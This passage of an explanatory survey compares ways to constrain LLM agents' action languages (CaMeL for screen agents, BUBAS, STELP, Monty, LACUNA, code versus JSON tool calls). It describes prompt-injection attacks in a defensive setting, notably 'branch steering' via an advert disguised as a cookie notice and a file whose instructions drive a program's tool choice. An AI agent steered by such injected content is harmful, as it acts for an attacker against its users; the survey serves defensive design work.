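*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work through the screen, using clicks and keystrokes. The planning model writes the program without access to the screen, so it has to include branches for everything that might appear there, such as a login page or a request to accept cookies. When the program runs, a reading model processes the screen, and its output determines which branches the program follows.

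| Average program | AgentDojo | Screen-based tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 41 |
| Branches | 4 | 40 |

About half of such a program goes unused in any one run. These agents reached at most 57% of the performance of leading models that could look at the screen before each action.

A fixed program also protects less here, because the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer, whereas "send email" always does the same thing. An advertiser could make an advert look like a cookie notice. The reading model would report a cookie notice, and the program would follow its prepared branch and click on the advert. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*, because the attacker adds no steps and only influences which of the existing ones run. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply, since a rule about clicks at certain coordinates would mean little.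 Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code, and using a second model to check the first. Both can catch mistakes, but an attacker can try to fool them too.

Even with well-defined functions, outside text can change values and which branch a program takes. If a program approves a code change whenever the model that reads it judges it correct, an attacker only has to mislead that model to get a change approved.

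### Tasks that take their instructions from outside

A program written in advance can't adapt to anything its author didn't foresee. If no headphones cost less than $200, the four-line program fails at its third line, because there is nothing to choose from. Piet and colleagues give the example of a user who mistypes "furniture" as "furnture". The fixed program searches for the misspelled word, finds nothing and stops, while a ReAct agent would probably correct the spelling. A careful planning model can include checks and alternatives for common problems like these.

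A request such as "do what my landlord's letter asks" is harder to plan for because the steps are in the letter. Garby and colleagues included a banking task of this kind, in which the agent must read a file and follow its instructions. With CaMeL's policies off, its planning model sometimes wrote a loop with a case for every tool, so the file's text could determine which tool ran. The program was fixed before anyone read the file, but it was an interpreter for whatever instructions the file contained, and it twice let through attacks that planning first should have stopped. The four attacks that succeeded against SPA when its label checks were off were all on the same task.

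A weaker language may not prevent this, because SPA's loops and conditions would be enough to write such an interpreter, even without arithmetic. Limiting which tools a program may use for a particular request does help, and so does checking the values that reach those tools, as CaMeL's policies and SPA's labels do.

Designers can also choose not to support such tasks. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose designs for agents "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". The researchers think the security is worth this limit. Piet and colleagues would keep ReAct for tasks that need it, such as open-ended research or work across many unfamiliar sites.

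If a fixed program fails, the agent shouldn't silently switch to ReAct, because an attacker could then cause a failure to trigger the switch. Piet and colleagues suggest that the agent stop and report the problem, or write a new program using only an error code and the user's clarification. If the user agrees, it could also continue step by step, but with read-only permission or separate approval for each change.

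## A small language, or a large one in a sandbox

The four-line program that bought headphones could call only the shop's own functions. A designer can enforce that limit by giving the model a small language that contains only those functions, or by letting it write ordinary Python or JavaScript and running the code in a sandbox that exposes only those functions. Either way, the designer chooses the agent's *action language*, the language in which it must write its actions.

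### Six operations for a discount rule

In *Why I Don't Want an LLM Generating Java Business Logic*, Verhas (2026) argues for a small language. He estimates that a discount rule needs about six operations, such as looking up an order, adding up its total and applying a discount. A model that writes the rule in Java can also use files, network connections and every library in the application, including the payments library, although nobody meant to grant this access. He thinks better models don't remove the problem, because even a model that never makes mistakes could write Java code that starts another program on the server.

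Verhas is building a small language called BUBAS, which runs inside Java applications. The application's developers write each operation in Java and give it a name, and BUBAS programs can use only those names. A rule modelled on his example might look like this:

```
PROGRAM LampDiscount(orderId INTEGER) RETURNS BOOLEAN
    DECLARE sale Order
    DECLARE total DECIMAL
    sale = LOAD_ORDER(orderId)
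    total = ORDER_TOTAL(sale)
    IF total > 500 THEN
        APPLY_DISCOUNT sale, 10
        RETURN TRUE
    END IF
    RETURN FALSE
END.
```

The program can pass `sale` to an operation but can't read its contents, so it can't get from the order to the customer's account balance unless the developers provide an operation for that. If the model writes `DELETE_ALL_ORDERS`, the program doesn't compile because the language doesn't define that name.

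Verhas cares even more about who can check the rule. The manager who knows which customers should get a discount usually can't read Java, and the programmer doesn't know whether $500 is the right threshold. The manager can read the program above, though much of its clarity comes from well-chosen operations, and a Python version with the same functions would be about as short. BUBAS adds some assurance that the next rule will look like this one, because the language has no data structures and keeps all variables in one place.

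He acknowledges the drawbacks. BUBAS limits what a program can name, but not what the named operations do. If the developers add an operation called `RUN_SHELL_COMMAND`, the model can use it to do almost anything on the server. Someone who understands the business also has to choose the operations before the model writes any rules, which isn't worth the trouble for a short-lived program. Route planning and other heavy computation stay in Java, behind an operation that BUBAS programs can call. His interpreter has no resource limits yet, so a program can loop forever, though he thinks a step limit would be a small addition.

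Some sandboxes start with access to nothing, and developers add only what the program needs. These sandboxes are allow-lists, like Verhas's vocabulary. He groups sandboxes with code review and static analysis as *deny-lists*, which require people to think of everything a program must not do, but that is true of only some sandboxes.

### Checking programs against a subset of Python

Designers can also start from a familiar language and remove parts of it. Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *STELP*, describe a system from the bank Capital One that lets each organisation choose its own subset of Python. It handles a program in three stages:

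1. A parser turns the program into a tree of its parts, such as loops, assignments and function calls.
2. A checker compares the tree with the organisation's list of permitted constructs and tools.
3. STELP carries out the program one statement at a time, with limits on how long each tool may take.

Shinde and colleagues tested STELP on 164 harmless programs and 470 versions into which a language model had inserted something dangerous, such as an endless loop or an attempt to read a private file. It blocked all the dangerous ones and allowed 98.1% of the harmless ones. CodeShield, a scanner from Meta that searches for known bad patterns, blocked 68% and allowed 93%. Most of the blocked programs had called a function or loaded a library that wasn't on the list, which supports Verhas's preference for allow-lists.

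The comparison favours STELP, however, because Shinde and colleagues set its permissions to the minimum that the harmless programs in the same test needed. An organisation can't do that for programs its model hasn't written yet, so it will probably either grant more permissions or reject more harmless programs.

The added delay was small, with a median of 0.19 milliseconds and a worst case of about half a second. When STELP blocked a program, another model generated an explanation of the problem for the model that had written the program. About 90% of programs were acceptable after fewer than two retries, but 8% needed more than ten.

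*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed subset of Python for a much narrower job. Its agent answers questions about medicines, such as how many reports of nausea a regulator has received for a particular drug. For each lookup, a model writes a short program that queries one database. The program may not contain "while" loops, classes, global variables or several other constructs, and it may load only four standard modules, for JSON, mathematics, text patterns and statistics. It can use built-in functions such as `sum` and `sorted`, but not `open`, which reads files, or `eval`.

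The checker rejected fewer than 1% of the programs. After a rejection, the agent sends the original question to the database's ordinary search function. Enforcing a strict subset therefore has little downside, because the user still gets a result, although perhaps a less precisely filtered one. Wang and colleagues log these failures but don't show them to the user.

A program can still run for a long time even if "while" is banned. Ordinary function definitions aren't banned, so a function can still call itself, and Python's regular expression module uses backtracking, which can be extremely slow. Wang and colleagues therefore also set a hard time limit, which fewer than 0.5% of database calls reached.

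### An interpreter that leaves out the outside world

The company Pydantic wrote *Monty*, a new interpreter for part of Python, instead of checking programs before ordinary Python runs them. By default, Monty gives programs no access to files, the network or the host's settings. A developer supplies functions that the program may call, and these run outside the sandbox and return only their results. If the shop supplies one function that lists the month's orders, a model can write a program that sorts them, averages them or finds the best-selling lamp, but the program can't email them to anyone.

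Pydantic's *Security Model* explains that Monty's isolation comes from the interpreter itself, which contains no code for operations that touch the host. This applies Verhas's argument about vocabulary to a general-purpose language. His warning also holds, because a function that runs shell commands would be just as dangerous if a developer supplied it to Monty.

Monty does have resource limits. A program that tries to create a trillion-character string gets an error before Monty reserves any memory. Monty can also pause a program when it calls one of the developer's functions, save its entire state and resume it later. For example, if the model's program calls a refund function, it can stay paused overnight until the shop's owner approves the refund, without keeping a process running.

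According to Pydantic's *Limitations*, Monty deliberately implements only enough Python for a model to express what it needs to. In *Running Pydantic’s Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, Willison (2026) writes that programs couldn't define classes when he tried Monty in February. He didn't think this mattered much, since a model can read the error message and try another approach. In May he had Claude examine a newer release, and *pydantic-monty investigation* (Willison, 2026) reports that programs using unsupported features generally stopped with a clear error.

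Pydantic advertises Monty's speed. By its own measurements, getting a new sandbox and running 1 + 1 in it takes 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 195 for a local Docker *container* (which gives a program a closed-off view of the operating system) and 1,500 for a remote sandboxing service. But Monty's workers were already running, while the others started from nothing. Pydantic also timed ten commands in a row, which took 0.4 milliseconds in Monty and 700 in Docker. Monty keeps its state between commands, whereas the Docker setup reran all the earlier commands each time, so it ran 55 commands in total (1 + 2 + ... + 10). Monty probably does start much faster than a container, but by a smaller factor than these figures suggest.

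### Checking the whole fragment before any of it runs

Stopping a program partway can do more harm than never starting it. In an example from Shinde and colleagues, a program searches Wikipedia, adds something to a database and then attempts a forbidden network connection. STELP blocks the last step only when the program reaches it, after the earlier steps have run.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having a compiler check each code fragment as a whole. It keeps nearly all of Scala, a general-purpose language with a strict type system. The surrounding program describes a task in English and specifies the type of result, and a model writes Scala code for it. If the compiler finds an unknown name or a wrong type anywhere in the code, none of it runs, and the model gets the error messages and tries again.

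Suppose an account holds $100 and the program prompts the model to subtract $50 and return the new balance as a whole number. The model writes one line that subtracts the money and another that returns the text "remaining: 50". The second line returns the wrong type, so the compiler rejects both lines and the balance stays at $100. Ordinary Python would have subtracted the money before any check caught the mistake, and a retry might have subtracted another $50.

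The check catches only mistakes the compiler can detect. A correctly typed program can still subtract the wrong amount or stop halfway because the network fails.

LACUNA can also use types to limit what code can access. With an experimental Scala feature called capture checking, the type of a piece of code records which files, connections and tools it can use. If the surrounding program gives the code only a file to read, the compiler rejects any attempt to send the contents over the network. Some Scala features bypass these checks, so Zhao and colleagues recommend a compiler setting that forbids those features.

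Zhao and colleagues ran AgentDojo's attacks against two models, and eight of 1,898 attempts succeeded. They point out that the compiler can't stop an attacker from misusing access that the task needs. For instance, an agent that must send emails may send one to the wrong person.

Writing typed code was hard for some of the models. On a benchmark of difficult web research, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the fragments from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On simulated conversations with a shop's customers, it rejected 22.4%, because the code also had to handle earlier answers and the shop's policies. The compiler rejected only 3.2% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's code for the shop conversations, but 89% of its code for a telephone company.

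| Customer-service tasks solved, of 392 | Ordinary tool calls | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 90.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.2% | 29.1% |

Zhao and colleagues describe the DeepSeek result as "on par" with ordinary tool calls, but a gap of 14 percentage points is about 55 tasks. They suspect that models write Scala less well than Python because they were trained on less of it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from Scala and how much from writing code at all.

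### Writing code or choosing from a menu

Most agents act through single tool calls written in JSON, a smaller action language than any of these. Such calls have no variables, loops or conditions, so the model has to carry information from one call to the next.

In 2024 Xingyao Wang and colleagues presented CodeAct, in which agents wrote Python instead. Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) report in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* that CodeAct achieved up to 20% higher success on tasks that need several tools, with 30% fewer turns. The models it tested are long out of date, but AI companies have since adopted the idea.

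The main advantage is that data can go from one tool to another without passing through the model. Suppose the shop's owner wants to know how many of 10,000 orders are still unpaid. With JSON calls, the model has to read all 10,000 and count, whereas with code it writes a loop and reads only the total. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (November 2025) gives the example of copying the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one service to another. With JSON calls, the text passes through the model twice, which can add 50,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Advanced tool use* notes that such intermediate results can also push more important information out of the model's context.

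Tool descriptions take up space too. In Anthropic's example, an agent that finds descriptions as it needs them uses 2,000 tokens instead of 150,000. Carey's *Code Mode* describes a Cloudflare server that offers more than 2,500 operations through two tools, one for searching the list of operations with code and one for running code that uses them. The two tools' descriptions take about 1,000 tokens, while describing a separate tool for every operation would take 1.17 million.

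These examples of savings come from companies that promote the method, and some of the savings don't depend on code. Carey mentions that Anthropic's coding agent can search for relevant tools and then call them in the ordinary way, although each tool it finds still uses tokens. The method can save little on a discount rule with six operations.

Varda and Pai suggest in *Code Mode* that code also succeeds because models have seen code from millions of real projects, but only a small, artificial set of tool calls. They found that agents could handle more tools, and more complicated ones, through TypeScript, though they give no measurements. Cloudflare sells the kind of sandbox this method requires, but it also uses the method widely. According to Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026), the method is on by default in all the company's portals that connect agents to several sets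 of tools.

Patel and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC compared JSON and Python on 309 tasks with 14 models. Eleven of the models did at least as well with Python as with JSON. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.2% with JSON and 82.8% with Python, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.8% with both. The other three, all older or smaller OpenAI models, scored 20 to 27 points lower with Python, mostly because they typed the characters `\n` where the script needed a line break. Their losses pulled Python's average across all 14 models down to 77.0%, compared with 78.6% for JSON. Without those three models, Python averaged 82.3% and JSON 78.0%.

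Code helped most with long lists of calls. When a task required more than about 70 calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 began leaving some out when it wrote them in JSON. With a script, it made every call, even when the task required 100.

The test gives less evidence about the main advantage of code, because its tools weren't real and only returned their inputs. When a task required the result of one call as the input to the next, the model had to work out that result itself and write it into the script. So the study shows that recent models can call functions correctly in Python, but not how well they write programs that handle data they haven't seen. LACUNA's customer-service test involved real results, and tool calls did better than code in it.

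Code doesn't have to give an agent more authority. In Varda and Pai's design, the sandbox has no internet access, and the program can call only the connected tools and can't read their passwords. A model that writes code can reach the same tools as one that sends JSON, but it can combine them more freely and do damage faster. A mistaken loop could cancel 10,000 orders in one step, whereas a person or a monitoring program might interrupt an agent that cancels them one at a time.

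Anthropic acknowledges that running a model's code requires a secure sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which direct JSON tool calls avoid. Under the rule of least power, direct calls are therefore the better default for an agent that makes a few simple calls, but not for one that has to combine thousands of results.

### Languages that models have hardly seen

If models write TypeScript well because they have seen so much of it, they should be worse at a language they have hardly seen, such as BUBAS. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra tested something close to this in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026). They gave six coding agents 80 short problems, such as sorting numbers, in each of four languages invented mostly as jokes or puzzles. In Whitespace, for example, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. The agents could run their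 code as often as they liked and had three attempts to pass hidden tests.

| Agent | Solved in the four unusual languages | Solved on SWE-Bench Verified, a test with ordinary Python projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest effort | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9% | 79.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% | 76.8% |

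The tasks in the two columns differ in difficulty, so only the spread of scores within each column can be compared. The agents' scores are within seven points of one another in Python but span 88 points in the unusual languages. The objection was therefore right about the cheaper models of early 2026 and mostly wrong about the best one, though newer models have since overtaken all six.

The strongest agents often avoided writing the unfamiliar language themselves. In Brainfuck, which has only eight one-character instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-character program directly for one problem, and it failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 characters of Brainfuck, which passed. When Sharma and colleagues forbade generating code this way, Opus solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79.

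This matters for Verhas's proposal, because a manager can't review 24,500 characters of generated code. An agent that uses Python to write in a smaller language also needs somewhere safe to run the Python. But the experiment probably overstates how hard a sensible small language would be for models, because Brainfuck is hard for people too, and BUBAS resembles BASIC, a beginners' language that models know well. The experiment also doesn't show that weak languages are hard for models, since Brainfuck is Turing-complete.

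Sharma and colleagues also found a way to help the weaker agents. Written advice to generate Brainfuck with Python made almost no difference, but a small library of working Python code for doing so raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 problems solved to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, although Haiku 4.5 reached only 7. Someone who introduces a new action language should therefore supply working code for the model to build on and a way to test its programs, whereas a subset of Python needs less preparation.

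### Comparing the designs, and using several at once

| | Small language, such as BUBAS | Subset of a familiar language, such as Monty's or DrugClaw's | Full language in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks it can cover | Those that its operations cover | Most short programs that process data | Almost anything, within what the sandbox can reach |
| Checks before running | Unknown names and unset variables | Forbidden constructs and modules, if there is a separate checker | None needed, though LACUNA checks names and types |
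| Who can read the programs | People who know the business | Programmers | Programmers, though the programs may be longer |
| Start-up cost | Little computing time, but someone must design the operations first | 0.8 milliseconds for Monty, by Pydantic's figures | A few milliseconds for Cloudflare's sandbox to more than a second for a remote service, by the vendors' figures |
| If the enclosure has a flaw | The program may reach whatever the surrounding application can | The program may reach whatever the interpreter's process can | A local sandbox may expose the computer it runs on, and a remote one mainly exposes the remote computer |

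A small interpreter is easier to get right, but if it runs inside the shop's main application, a flaw could expose the customer database. A container has far more code that could contain flaws, but it can run on a computer that holds nothing valuable. Pydantic offers a version of Monty that runs remotely for this reason, and pays people who report ways to escape the sandbox.

Designers can combine the two by running a small language inside a sandbox, which still contains a program that exploits a bug in the language's interpreter. Willison ran Monty inside WebAssembly, which browsers use to isolate compiled programs, so a program that escaped Monty would still be in the browser's sandbox. The sandbox adds less protection if one mistake can defeat both layers, for example because they share a faulty component.

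The shop could have the model write discount rules in a language with six operations, and the manager could read the rules before anyone uses them. The shop could then run the interpreter in a separate process, with a time limit and a database account that can change discounts but not delete orders. Nobody could list every question about last month's sales in advance, so for those the same model could write Python that runs in Monty with one function that reads orders.

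Like the mistaken refund limit in Cedar, a discount of 50% instead of 5% would still get through unless the manager noticed it or the developers had set a maximum inside the discount operation.
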